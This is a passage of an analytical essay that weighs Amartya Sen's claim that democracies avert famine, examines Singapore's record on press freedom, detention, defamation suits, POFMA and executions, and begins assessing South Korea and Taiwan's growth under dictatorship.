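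China had the opposite experience. Sen uses an estimate that famine killed nearly 30 million people there between 1958 and 1961, during and after Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform the economy rapidly. The lowest serious estimates are a little over 16 million. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests and were afraid to admit the truth, and no newspaper could contradict them. In 1959 and 1960 the country's leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The state therefore took 28% of the crop from the countryside in 1959, compared with 17% or less before the famine, and its net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959. Sen stresses that because the government faced no opposition party, free press or election, it kept its policies for three years while they were killing millions. But the false figures would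 have misled even a ruler who cared about the peasants. Mao conceded in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below.

Some evidence for the mechanism also comes from within India. From 1958 to 1992, a 10% fall in a state's food production was associated with a 1% rise in government food distribution where newspaper circulation was about average, and a 2.3% rise where circulation was at the 75th percentile. Newspapers in local languages accounted for the difference, while those in English and Hindi had no effect. State governments also responded more where turnout had been high and the parties were closely matched.

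### The disputed cases

Bihar, a poor state in northern India, suffered a severe drought in 1966 and 1967. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze, his frequent co-author, listed it among the famines that India had averted. The political scientists Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, were more skeptical. Official figures suggest 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, or about 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in a population of roughly 50 million. The figures are poor, and demographers have concluded that they neither establish nor rule out a large death toll. Drèze, writing alone, found "precious little evidence" for the official claim that nobody had starved.

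The central government was slow to help Bihar during the drought because it regarded the state government as incompetent, although the same party ran both. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tonnes of grain, half of what it had asked for, most of it from the United States. An approaching election gave the state government a reason to hide the famine, and it refused to declare one. But the election also brought in a new government, which did declare a famine.

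Floods in early 2001 cut Malawi's maize crop by about 30%, and famine followed in 2002. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, presents this as a counterexample to Sen. Malawi had a varied and fairly free press, and international observers had judged its 1999 election, which had a 94% turnout, substantially free and fair. Estimates of the deaths range from 300 to 85,000. The highest are scaled up from local surveys and count all hunger-related deaths, including some that would have happened in an ordinary year. Rubin thinks the excess deaths ran into the thousands.

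Sen's defenders can argue that a free press could hardly protect the many Malawians it did not reach. In a survey in 2000, 43% said they had never got news from a newspaper, and the government controlled the only national radio stations. But Rubin's own explanation is more awkward for Sen. He argues that the government took food security seriously but was weak, depended on foreign donors and had fallen out with them. If so, the government had a motive to prevent famine but lacked the money, and prevention is easy only for a government that can pay for it.

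Niger in 2005 is a similar case. It was an electoral democracy, and its president denied reports of hunger while aid agencies appealed for food. In *The Ripple that Drowns?*, the economic historian Ó Gráda (2007) treats both Niger and southern Africa in 2002 as crop failures in which public action, markets and food aid limited the excess deaths. Whether either case counts against Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial", and Sen never gave a number.

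The hardest case for Sen is Sudan in 1988, when famine killed about 250,000 people under an elected government, most of them in the south, which was at war with that government. Sen did not discuss Sudan in the lecture, but he did discuss Ireland, which was part of the United Kingdom during its famine in the 1840s. He argued that the social distance between London and the Irish was so great that Britain was in effect ruling a colony. That is a fair description of Ireland, and something similar could be true of southern Sudan, but accepting this explanation limits his claim considerably. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), an academic blog post, argues that a democratic government can starve a group of citizens if it can identify them and does not care about them. Elections protect the people whose votes or sympathies a government needs, and in a divided country that may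 not be everyone.

Autocrats also don't always let people starve. The same post lists Ethiopia and Eritrea, which it calls entirely undemocratic, among the countries that averted famine in 2002 and 2003. An autocrat may fear that a famine will bring him down even without an election.

### What the numbers show

Plümper and Neumayer found 35 deadly famines in data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, 23 of which killed fewer than a thousand people. Nine of the 35 happened in democracies. Slightly under a third of the countries were democratic, so democracies had deadly famines nearly as often as their share of the countries would suggest.

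Famines in democracies were smaller, with an average death toll of about 43,000, compared with 82,000 in autocracies. Each average depends heavily on a single famine, Sudan's in 1988 for democracies and Bangladesh's in 1974, which killed an estimated 1.5 million people, for autocracies. Without those two, the averages fall to roughly 17,000 and 25,000. However, the comparison favors autocracies because the period begins after the Great Leap famine and North Korea is excluded due to gaps in the data.

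Plümper and Neumayer then controlled for income, population, civil war and food aid. Each step up Freedom House's seven-point scale of political rights was associated with a little under half as many deaths. Another common measure of democracy gave a weaker result in the same direction. Food aid also reduced deaths more in democracies. Their explanation is that an autocrat can stay in power by feeding a small elite, while an elected government needs the support of too many people to do the same.

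These estimates are rough because they rest on only 35 famines, but they fit the case histories. Sen was right that mass starvation is less likely to continue unchecked in a democracy, but if he meant that it never happens in one, he was wrong. A defender of the stronger claim could argue that Sudan in 1988 was not a functioning democracy, but if a famine is enough to disqualify a country, the claim is true by definition.

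Sen's claim about famine concerns poor countries. Nobody expects a famine in Singapore, with or without elections. His more general idea, that people miss democracy most when something goes badly wrong, might also apply to a rich autocracy. Sen thought the Asian financial crisis illustrated this, and blamed the crisis partly on a lack of public scrutiny in South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia. Indonesia is a better example of the harms of autocracy than South Korea and Thailand, which were democracies at the time. Its poor had put up with Suharto while incomes were rising, and when the economy collapsed they had no effective way of making the government share out the losses.

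### The deaths that are not news

The most damaging evidence against a simple preference for democracy comes from Sen himself. In the 1980s he and Drèze compared ordinary mortality in China with that in India, which had a free press and regular elections. India's death rate was 12 per thousand people a year and China's was 7. For India's 1986 population of 781 million, that difference amounts to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, the extra deaths in India every eight years outnumbered all the deaths in China's great famine.

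Drèze and Sen attributed this to what newspapers report. They report a famine because it offers crowds, photographs and a minister to blame, but not the deaths of children from diarrhoea after years of poor food, even when millions die this way. China's government had meanwhile built a network of rural clinics and public food distribution out of ideological commitment, without any electoral pressure.

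The comparison between China and India shows that political rights protect people against some dangers much better than others, and that counting only famine deaths leaves out most deaths. It does not show that autocracy caused China's better health. Kerala achieved comparable results within India's democracy, so elections did not prevent them. China's progress was also insecure, since rural health insurance shrank rapidly after the economic reforms of 1979.

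Something similar may be true of abuses by the state. A massacre in the capital will probably lose an elected government votes. But a village constable who slaps every suspect he brings in may go on doing it under successive elected governments, because the suspects are poor and the slaps are not newsworthy. If so, a free press and elections are a better guide to whether a country will have a catastrophe than to how its police behave day to day.

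### What the emperors prove

Sen's history is open to the objection that Lee was talking mainly about East Asia. Sen knew this and quoted Lee's list of the countries he meant. Of Sen's examples, only Confucius and the Buddhist traditions of East Asia count against this narrower thesis. But Lee had added that Indian culture emphasises similar values, and the governments at Bangkok claimed to speak for a region that stretched to Syria. Sen needed the Indian examples of Ashoka and Akbar to answer these wider claims.

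A more serious objection is that old texts do not show how people rank their values now. The thesis is that Asians put order ahead of liberty, which people can do even if they know about liberty and value it. Ashoka's edicts are evidence of what one emperor wanted his subjects to believe, but not of what they did believe or of what Singaporeans now think about press licensing. The surveys are more relevant, and they support Lee more than the edicts do.

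Sen (2012) offers a reply to this in *The Global Status of Human Rights*, though he was not writing about Lee. He argues that a claim to a human right is sound if it would survive open and informed discussion, including criticism from distant people who do not share local prejudices. A right is not discredited because a repressive society ignores it, since nobody there has been free to argue for it. This is a good reason to distrust polls taken under censorship, but it is less help in deciding what an open discussion would conclude. Sen allows the scrutiny to be imagined as well as actual, so a Singaporean minister could imagine a debate that supports the minister's own view. The way to find out is to hold the debate, which is an argument for free speech that does not depend on anyone's cultural heritage.

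Ashoka and Akbar create a different problem for Sen because they were autocrats. Nobody elected Akbar or could remove him, yet his subjects had more freedom of worship than people in much of Europe. Sen cites Akbar to show that tolerance is not foreign to Asia, but Akbar's reign also shows, as defenders of good autocracy believe, that tolerance does not require democracy.

Akbar's next two successors broadly kept to his policy of religious tolerance, which lasted about a century, longer than most of today's democracies have existed. Then the sons of the emperor Shah Jahan fought over the throne. The eldest, Dara Shikoh, was his father's favourite and had helped to translate Hindu scriptures into Persian. His younger brother Aurangzeb killed him, imprisoned their father for life and, according to Sen, violated many of the basic human rights of Hindus. In a letter of protest from the period,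 which some historians attribute to the Hindu king Shivaji, the writer told Aurangzeb that the tribute he demanded from Hindus was "repugnant to justice". One of Aurangzeb's sons rebelled in 1681, in alliance with Hindu kingdoms, but was defeated.

Sen calls Aurangzeb something of an exception among the Mughals. He was, but one such emperor was enough to restrict Hindus' freedom of worship, which had depended on which brother won a war of succession. Hindus had done nothing to cause the change, and they could do nothing to reverse it short of joining a rebellion. Elected governments also persecute minorities, as Sen acknowledged when he wrote about sectarian politicians in India, but they have to keep winning votes to stay in power.

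Sen's critique badly weakens the Asian values thesis as an excuse for repression. A government can no longer defend a ban on a newspaper by saying that its people's civilisation does not value newspapers, and it has to say what good the ban does. But Sen's argument does not show that every autocracy protects rights badly, and Akbar's reign is evidence that some do not. Singapore's leaders could accept everything Sen wrote about Confucius and the emperors and still argue that their police, courts and prisons compare well with India's.

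## Singapore's rights record

Singapore's record is best on ordinary physical safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 98% of residents said they felt safe walking alone at night, the highest share of any country. The murder rate is well below one per 100,000 people a year, and years can pass between fatal police shootings. Lum reported that Singapore ranked first for order and security in the World Justice Project's 2026 index.

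The government is also unusually free of corruption. The *Rule of Law Index* page of the state's Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (CPIB) gives Singapore's score for absence of corruption in the 2025 index as 0.93 out of 1, second among 143 countries. Singapore came third in the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index, behind Denmark and Finland, according to *Singapore ranks 3rd among the world's most transparent countries in 2026* (2026), by Thailand's Public Relations Department. In October 2024 a judge sentenced S. Iswaran, a former transport minister, to a year in prison for taking gifts in office and obstructing justice, well above the sentence prosecutors had sought. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) describes him as the first political official in decades to face a corruption trial. The CPIB reports to the prime minister, but its director can pursue a case against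 the prime minister's wishes if the elected president agrees.

Businesses trust the courts to enforce their contracts. When someone asked Goh Keng Swee, a former deputy prime minister, what advantage Singapore would have as China developed, he answered "the rule of law and the sanctity of contracts". K. Shanmugam, a senior minister, told that story in a November 2026 speech reported in AsiaOne's *Survival, trust and 'the sanctity of contracts'* (2026). Property is less secure in law than in practice. Singapore's constitution, unlike Malaysia's, contains no right to property, and a 1966 law let the state take private land cheaply. The state has paid full market value only since 2007.

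Much of that land went to public housing. About four in five residents now live in government-built flats, and most own them on 99-year leases. Life expectancy is over 83. These are achievements, but public housing also gives the government a hold over voters. Before the 1997 election Goh Chok Tong, by then prime minister, warned that districts that voted for the opposition would go to the back of the queue for renovation.

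Most believers can worship as they like. Freedom House gives religious freedom 3 points out of 4. Shanmugam cited a 2023 Gallup poll in which 92% of respondents called Singapore a good place for racial minorities. The clearest exception is the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose organisation the government deregistered in 1972 because its members refuse military service. Young men who still refuse typically spend about three years in military detention. The law also lets the government restrain preachers who stir up hostility between faiths or mix religion with politics. The government defends this power by citing the 1964 riots between Malays and Chinese, which killed more than 30 people.

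### Press, assembly and association

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation based in Paris, ranked Singapore 123rd of 180 countries and territories in 2026. The Online Citizen's *Singapore holds 123rd place in 2026 RSF press freedom index* (2026) reports that Singapore came 75th for journalists' physical security, with 84 points out of 100, but 164th for the laws they work under, with 25. Regulators suspended The Online Citizen's own licence under those laws in 2021 because it would not declare all its sources of funding, and it now publishes from Taiwan.

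A 1974 law requires newspapers to hold a licence. It also created "management shares" for government-approved holders, each carrying 200 votes on appointing or dismissing directors and staff. Today the main newspaper group is a non-profit company to which the government has promised up to S$180 million a year, and the state's investment company owns the main broadcaster. Lee Kuan Yew gave the classic defence in 1971, when he told foreign editors that press freedom must come second to "the primacy of purpose of an elected government". Voters had elected him and not the editors, but they also need to hear what is wrong with a government before they decide whether to re-elect it.

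The law on assembly is stricter still. Under the Public Order Act of 2009, one person can count as an assembly. In 2018 the activist Jolovan Wham posed for a photograph outside a court building, holding a sheet of paper that asked prosecutors to drop the charges against two men. A court fined him S$3,000. Citizens can demonstrate without a police permit in one park, Speakers' Corner, if they avoid race and religion. A yearly gay rights rally there has drawn thousands. The government argues that permits keep the peace in a crowded, multi-ethnic city. That might justify stopping a march through a Malay neighbourhood, but Wham's protest did not threaten the peace.

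Groups of ten or more people generally have to register, and the registrar can refuse them. Nearly all unions belong to a congress with close ties to the ruling People's Action Party (PAP), whose ministers have often led it. Freedom House gives Singapore 1 out of 4 each for freedom of assembly, unions and non-governmental organisations, and 2 for the freedom to express personal views. This fits the way people there complain about ministers fairly freely in private but are more careful when they organise.

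### Detention without trial

The Internal Security Act lets the government detain someone without trial for up to two years and renew the detention order any number of times. The government inherited this power from the British, who had used it against communist insurgents.

On 2 February 1963 the security police arrested more than 110 people in Operation Coldstore. They included leaders of the Barisan Sosialis, the main opposition party, which fought that September's election without them. One detainee, the doctor Lim Hock Siew, remained in custody until 1982. The government has always said that the detainees were part of a communist conspiracy, and communists were active in Singapore at the time. Historians disagree about the evidence. Thum Ping Tjin argues from British files that there was no such conspiracy, while Kumar Ramakrishna thinks the threat was real. The detainees were held under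 a law meant to avoid trials, so no court tested the evidence at the time.

The case for Operation Spectrum is weaker. In May and June 1987 the police detained 22 people, many of them Catholic social workers, lawyers and members of a theatre company, and accused them of a Marxist plot to overthrow the state. Most were free by the end of the year. When nine former detainees publicly alleged mistreatment in 1988, the police rearrested eight of them. S. Dhanabalan, a PAP minister at the time, later left the cabinet partly because he was uneasy about the arrests. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then a PAP politician and now president, said in 2001 that most of the detainees he knew had been social activists who "were not out to subvert the system".

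Some of the detainees challenged their detention in court. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal ordered their release on technical grounds, but added that judges could examine whether the government had good reasons for a detention. The police released the detainees and arrested them again. In January 1989 Parliament amended the law and the constitution so that courts could check only whether the government had followed the correct procedure.

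In his 2026 speech, Shanmugam called the act an exception to the rule of law and defended it by pointing to its safeguards. A detainee can appeal to an advisory board chaired by a Supreme Court judge, and if the board recommends release, the elected president can order it against the minister's wishes. These safeguards offer some protection, but the board sits in private, and the detainee may not see all the evidence. In recent years the government has used the act mainly against people it accuses of jihadist or far-right extremism, some of them teenagers. It has not carried out another operation like Spectrum, though no law would prevent it from doing so.

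### Defamation and the courts

Since the 1970s the government has used civil suits more than detention against political opponents. Ministers have sued opposition politicians for defamation and almost always won. The damages can bankrupt a politician and end a career, because an undischarged bankrupt cannot sit in Parliament. J. B. Jeyaretnam, who in 1981 became the first opposition member elected since independence, went bankrupt in 2001 and lost his seat. In 2021 a judge ordered the blogger Leong Sze Hian to pay Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, S$133,000 for sharing an article on Facebook without comment. Leong raised the money from the public.

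The government says that a leader accused of corruption should have to clear his name in court, where he can be cross-examined. This is a reasonable argument for letting politicians sue but a poor one for large damages, which frighten critics who cannot prove accusations that may be true. Singapore's courts have declined to adopt the American rule, which requires a politician to show that the critic knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

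Freedom House gives Singapore 1 out of 4 for judicial independence, and Jeyaretnam's case helps explain why. After he was convicted in 1986 over his party's accounts, he lost his seat in Parliament and his right to practise law. In 1988 the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court for such matters, restored his right to practise and said he had suffered "a grievous injustice". The cabinet would not recommend a pardon. Parliament restricted appeals to London in 1989 and abolished them in 1994.

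That history is now old, and few people doubt the honesty of Singapore's judges in a shipping dispute or a divorce. In a speech reported in CNA's *Singapore's rule of law balances individual rights with collective needs* (2026), Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon said courts must respect the government's mandate to make complex policy decisions while keeping its powers within the law. But the PAP has held more than the two-thirds of seats needed to amend the constitution in every parliament since 1968, and judges who keep a government within the law may not restrain it much when its party can change that law.

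### A correction order, from issue to appeal

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) of 2019 allows any minister to act against a false statement of fact online if the minister thinks doing so is in the public interest. The usual order, a correction direction, lets the person leave the post up but requires a notice saying that it contains a falsehood, with a link to the government's account. An individual who disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. In 2024, according to Freedom House, the orders went to LinkedIn, several news sites, the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam and the Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty.

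In June 2019 the Singapore Democratic Party, a small opposition party, published an article about foreign labour that referred to "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians. On 14 December, in an early use of the law, the manpower minister, Josephine Teo, issued correction directions against the article and two related Facebook posts.

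The dispute was partly about the word "proportion". Suppose a country has 1,000 professionals, and in one year employers lay off ten of them and 40 other workers. The next year they lay off eight professionals and 12 others. Professionals have risen from 20% to 40% of the people laid off, but a professional's chance of losing a job has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. The party said it had meant professionals' share of layoffs, and the minister read the sentence as a claim about their chance of losing a job.

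The party had to post the notices at once, because an appeal does not suspend a direction. Before appealing, it had to ask the minister to cancel the directions, which it did on 3 January 2020. She refused three days later, and the party went to the High Court on 8 January. The court could set a direction aside only if the party had not communicated the statement in Singapore, if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, or if compliance was technically impossible. It could not decide in such an appeal whether the correction served the public interest.

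Justice Ang Cheng Hock heard the case in private and dismissed it on 5 February. He held that the minister had to prove the statement false. He found that she had done so, because a reasonable reader would have understood the statement as she did and her figures refuted it. In October 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside part of one direction and upheld the rest. It also held that the recipient of a direction must first make at least an initial case against it. Singapore had held a general election before that ruling, and the notices stayed up throughout the campaign.

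The government argues that a correction adds information, since readers can still see the original and judge for themselves, and that an appeal is fast and cheap. The High Court did rule in less than a month, and the party's wording was at best ambiguous. But a minister in Singapore who thinks an opponent has misused a statistic can do more than issue a press release, as a minister elsewhere would. She can make the opponent publish her reply under a notice that the original is false, and the opponent has no such power over her.

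The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA) of 2021 goes further in some respects. The home affairs minister can order platforms to block content or accounts involved in a foreign influence campaign. Officials can also designate people as "politically significant", which obliges them to declare foreign donations and links. Appeals against the minister's orders go to a tribunal headed by a judge, and the ordinary courts can review only the procedure. Foreign influence campaigns are a danger for a small state, and the first individual the government designated, in 2024, was a businessman with links to China. But the act defines acting for a foreigner so broadly that a local activist who works with an overseas charity could reasonably worry about it.

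### Executions and caning

Singapore's police seldom kill anyone, but the state executes people for offences that most countries punish with prison. It hanged nine people in 2024 and 17 in 2025, the most since 2003, according to BBC News' *Singapore executes three men for drug offences over two days* (2025). Malay Mail (2026) reported that 15 of the 17 were hanged for drug offences. By 30 September 2026 the state had hanged another 19, all for drug offences, according to Amnesty International's *Southeast Asia* (2026).

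Singapore's law prescribes death for trafficking more than 15 grams of pure heroin, according to Hands Off Cain's *Singapore* (2025). AsiaOne's *Singapore hangs 79-year-old stateless man convicted of heroin trafficking* (2026) reported the execution of a man who had trafficked 24.81 grams. Tello's *Singapore Executes Man for Cannabis Importation Amid Rising Drug-Related Executions* (2026) reported an execution for importing cannabis.

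Capital Punishment Justice Project's *Singapore* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and two other groups, objects to the trials as well as the sentence. The law presumes that anyone who has more than a certain quantity of drugs intends to traffic them, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The death sentence is then normally mandatory. A judge can spare someone who merely carried the drugs, but generally only if the prosecution certifies that the courier gave substantial help in disrupting trafficking. Amnesty International's *Singapore* describes the case of Pannir Selvam Pranthaman, a Malaysian. The trial judge found that he had only transported the 51.84 grams of heroin he brought in, but the prosecution issued no certificate, and the state hanged him in October 2025. The rule can do the most harm to low-ranking couriers, who may know too little about the people they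 work for to give such help.

Clemency is very rare. In August 2025 President Tharman granted the first in a capital case since 1998, as Amnesty International's *Singapore* (2025) noted.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows executions only for the "most serious crimes", which United Nations experts take to mean intentional killing. Singapore has not joined the covenant but uses its language. The Central Narcotics Bureau's *Execution of Two Convicted Drug Traffickers* (2026) says that capital punishment is only for "the most serious crimes" and counts trafficking among them because of the harm drugs do to addicts, their families and society.

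The government argues that executions deter traffickers. After it made death mandatory in 1990 for trafficking more than 1,200 grams of opium, the average amount that traffickers carried fell by 66% within four years. This suggests that traffickers know the threshold, but it does not show that less opium entered the country, because they could have made more trips with smaller loads. There is a better comparison for murder. *Executions, Deterrence, and Homicide* (Zimring, Fagan and Johnson, 2010) compares Singapore with Hong Kong, which had no executions during the period studied. Singapore's execution rate rose sharply in the early 1990s and later fell by about 95%, yet the two cities' murder rates followed similar paths. This is evidence against a large effect on murder, but drug traffickers plan ahead and may respond differently.

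Xinhua's *Nearly 87 pct of Singaporeans support death penalty for most serious crimes* (2026) reports that nearly 87% of respondents to a 2025 home ministry survey supported the death penalty for the most serious crimes, including large-scale trafficking. This gives some support to Kausikan's argument that Singaporeans should decide such things for themselves. But the government commissioned the survey and has ordered the country's best-known campaigners against executions to label their posts as false, so Sen's point about opinions formed without open discussion applies.

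Courts can also sentence men under 50 to as many as 24 strokes of a rattan cane, which break the skin and often leave scars. Parliament extended the penalty in 2025 by making at least six strokes mandatory for scammers. The Court of Appeal held in 2015 that caning is not torture, but United Nations human rights bodies regard judicial corporal punishment as a breach of the ban on torture and cruel treatment. Kausikan agrees that torture is wrong everywhere, but this settles little because Singapore and the UN bodies disagree about what counts as torture.

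### Migrants, private data and section 377A

More than a million people work in Singapore on permits for lower-paid jobs. Their permission to stay depends on their employer. They need official consent to marry a citizen or permanent resident, and women who become pregnant usually have to leave. Many of the men live in crowded dormitories, where about 47% of residents had caught Covid-19 by the end of 2020. The authorities confined them to their dormitories and worksites long after other people in Singapore could move freely. The government points out that migrants come by choice to earn far more than they could at home, and it has since required more space in new dormitories. Both points are fair, but the rest of the population would not accept such restrictions on itself, and migrant workers cannot vote.

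During the pandemic, ministers assured the public that TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system, would be used only to trace infections, and nearly 80% of residents joined. In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could demand the data under their ordinary powers and had already done so in a murder investigation. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he had not thought of those powers when he gave the assurance. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law limiting police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. The government broke its promise but responded to criticism within a month, which many elected governments would not have done. The law did not give residents an enforceable right. Singapore's constitution has no explicit right to privacy, and its main data protection law does not bind public agencies.

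Gay men gained more when Parliament repealed Section 377A of the penal code in 2022. The British had introduced the law in 1938 to make sex between men a crime, and the government had promised in 2007 not to enforce it actively. Shanmugam said that most governments would have left the matter to the courts, whereas his had consulted religious and other groups and looked for consensus. Parliament could still reverse the repeal. It also amended the constitution to protect laws that define marriage as between a man and a woman from legal challenge, so gay Singaporeans can no longer win the right to marry in court.

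### Law as an instrument and as a limit

*200 years of law* (2026), a sponsored article in The Straits Times, explains the rule of law as meaning that nobody is above the law, "not even the government", and that independent courts apply it equally. The legal scholar Jothie Rajah thinks the government has changed what the phrase means. In *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012), she argues that the government uses properly enacted statutes to limit political freedom, and justifies them by constantly describing Singapore as small and vulnerable. In her view, because the government follows procedure and treats businesses well, it can claim the prestige of the rule of law while weakening its protection of critics.

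Rajah based her argument on the history of particular statutes. Parliament made caning a punishment for vandalism in 1966, when opposition activists were putting up posters and painting slogans against the American war in Vietnam. The public now thinks of the law as a measure against graffiti. In 1986 the Law Society, which represents lawyers, criticised a bill that restricted foreign publications. Parliament then barred the society from commenting on legislation unless the government asked it to. Such a law doesn't expose lawyers to arbitrary arrest, but it stops the public from hearing from the people best placed to explain what a bill will do.

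The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet drew a more favourable conclusion from similar facts. In *Authoritarian Constitutionalism* (2015), he argued that a state can fall between a liberal democracy and a dictatorship with a sham constitution, and he used Singapore as his main example. In the kind of state he described, a dominant party makes all the important decisions and punishes opponents with measures such as libel judgments, but it does not arrest them arbitrarily. It allows a good deal of criticism and counts the votes honestly, and the courts enforce the law with reasonable independence.

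Tushnet doubted that self-interest alone explains this restraint. A ruler who obeys the law only to please investors should break it whenever investors are unlikely to notice, and Singapore's rulers seem more consistent than that. He suggested that such rulers may have some real commitment to constitutional limits. This is plausible for the Singapore of the 2010s, but harder to reconcile with 1989, when the government changed the constitution within weeks of losing a court case over detention.

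Rajah and Tushnet both describe rulers who govern through law and could change most of it. Whether these rulers continue to restrain themselves depends on their reason for doing so, which could be a commitment that the next generation of leaders may not share or a need for foreign capital that may not last. Singapore has had four prime ministers without a collapse in its standards, which is better evidence of durability than most autocracies have, although all four came from the same party.

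### Why the indices disagree

Singapore ranked 16th for the rule of law in 2025, but Freedom House scores it 48 out of 100 and rates it "Partly Free", and V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy. As with India and China, these assessments differ mostly because the organisations count different things.

The World Justice Project's *Singapore Ranks 17 out of 140 in Rule of Law Index* (2022) places Singapore third for both absence of corruption and order, seventh for criminal justice and regulatory enforcement, and eighth for civil justice. Singapore came only 30th for constraints on government, 35th for open government and 39th for fundamental rights, where it ranked 35th of 43 high-income countries. By these measures, it administers the law very well but treats critics worse than most rich countries do. Lum reported that the World Justice Project's 2026 results showed no decline in the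 power of Singapore's judges to check the government, but did show that civic freedoms were shrinking.

Freedom House gives little credit for good administration, but Singapore's low score reflects limits on civil liberties as well as weak elections. Singapore gets 19 of the 40 points for political rights and 29 of the 60 for civil liberties, about 48% in each case, so leaving out elections would hardly change the result. The larger gap is within civil liberties, where Singapore earns 12 of 16 points for personal autonomy, which covers matters such as movement, property and marriage, but only 3 of 12 for the freedom to assemble and organise. Singaporeans can choose a job, a spouse and a religion with little interference, but they need permission to hold a march.

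Freedom House also gives Singapore only 2 out of 4 for protection from illegitimate physical force and freedom from war. The country has no war and hardly any street violence, so the most likely explanation is lawful violence such as caning. The World Justice Project's measure of order, which covers crime, political violence and private vengeance, does not count lawful violence.

### Is Singapore an autocracy?

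Some people would not call Singapore an autocracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, has classed it as a "flawed democracy", the same category as the United States. In the general election of May 2025 the PAP won 65.6% of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. The Workers' Party, the main opposition, won the other ten seats and about half the vote in the districts it contested. Nobody seriously disputes the count. On this view, Singaporeans could vote the government out and have chosen not to, which would be unsurprising given the housing, the safety and the honest police.

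Critics object that the government shapes the contest before anyone votes. A committee of officials working under the prime minister redraws the districts, and in 2025 it published the new map less than two months before polling day. Most seats are in districts where parties must field a team of four or five candidates, which is hard for small parties. The 2025 campaign lasted nine days, and the mainstream press favored the government, as it usually does.

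The case of Pritam Singh, the leader of the Workers' Party, is evidence for both sides. In 2021 a Workers' Party MP admitted lying to Parliament about how the police had treated a rape victim. A parliamentary committee dominated by the PAP investigated, and prosecutors later charged Singh with lying to the committee about how he had handled the matter. In February 2025 a judge convicted him after an open trial and fined him S$7,000 on each of two charges. A fine of S$10,000 on a single charge would have cost him his seat. His party kept all its seats in the election three months later. After he lost his appeal, Parliament voted that he was unfit to be leader of the opposition, and the prime minister removed him from that official position in January 2026. An autocrat who wanted to destroy Singh could have done much worse, but the governing party in a secure democracy does not usually decide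 whether its chief opponent remains leader of the opposition.

Singapore is probably an autocracy, though a mild one, if the test is whether voters can realistically remove the government. But an outsider cannot tell whether a government would accept defeat until it loses. *Democracy and Development* (Przeworski et al., 2000) counted Botswana as a dictatorship because its ruling party had never lost an election. That party lost in 2024, after 58 years in power, and the president conceded within days. Malaysia's ruling coalition had also lost an election and given up power in 2018. The PAP might do the same, but Lee Kuan Yew gave some reason to doubt it. In 2006, he defended the elected president's power to block spending from the national reserves by saying that without this safeguard, the army would have to step in after a "freak result" at the polls.

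## South Korea and Taiwan under dictatorship, and the argument from growth

Singapore's record cannot show whether authoritarian rule promotes economic development, as the Lee hypothesis holds, because the same party has governed throughout the country's rise. South Korea and Taiwan are better test cases because both grew quickly under dictators who killed and imprisoned opponents, and both have now been democracies for about three decades. They are also the main examples for a bolder claim, that repression made development possible and development then made rights possible.

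### Park Chung-hee's Korea

General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961. He then won three presidential elections. In the last, in 1971, he beat Kim Dae-jung, Lee's later critic, by about eight percentage points. In October 1972 he declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and imposed a new constitution, which he called Yushin, or "revitalisation". Under it, an electoral college he controlled chose the president, who could serve any number of terms, pick a third of the assembly and rule by emergency decree. A decree of January 1974 made criticising the constitution punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

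In April 1975 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld death sentences on eight men whom the government accused of building a secret party for North Korea. Interrogators had tortured them. The state hanged all eight less than a day after the ruling. A Seoul court acquitted them in a retrial in 2007.

Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, took control of the army that December and extended martial law to the whole country the following May. Students in Gwangju protested, and paratroopers beat and shot them. Residents took up arms and drove the soldiers out, but the army retook the city on 27 May. In 1995, state prosecutors counted 193 dead, 166 of them civilians. Dozens more people disappeared, and some unofficial estimates of the death toll are much higher.

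In the same years South Korea had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. Output rose by about 10% a year from 1963 to 1979, and income per person more than tripled during Park's rule.

### Taiwan under martial law

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government ruled Taiwan under martial law from May 1949 to July 1987. Its troops had already crushed an uprising there in 1947, killing between 18,000 and 28,000 people according to a report the government commissioned in the 1990s. The decades of political trials that followed are known as the White Terror. Military courts dealt with about 140,000 people, according to a widely cited official estimate, and estimates of the executions usually run from 3,000 to 4,000. A state commission that reviewed the surviving case files between 2018 and 2022 documented fewer executions, but still more than 1,000. The files also show that Chiang personally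 ordered the execution of some people whom judges had sentenced to prison.

Taiwan's income per person grew by about 6% a year under martial law, and was roughly nine times as high at the end as at the start.

### Did the policies need repression?

Sen thought economists largely agreed on what had worked in East Asia: competition, exports, schooling, land reform, and public incentives for investment and industry. He thought a democracy could do all of this. South Korea's history mostly supports him. An elected National Assembly passed the land reform law in 1949, twelve years before Park's coup. The state bought farmland from owners with more than about three hectares and sold it to their tenants. By 1960, the year before the coup, more than nine in ten children were enrolled in primary school.

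The timing of Park's policies also fits poorly with the Lee hypothesis. He began his export drive in the mid-1960s, when he still had to win elections, though they were far from fair. The economy grew by about 10% a year both then and under Yushin, so the harshest part of his rule brought no visible gain in growth.

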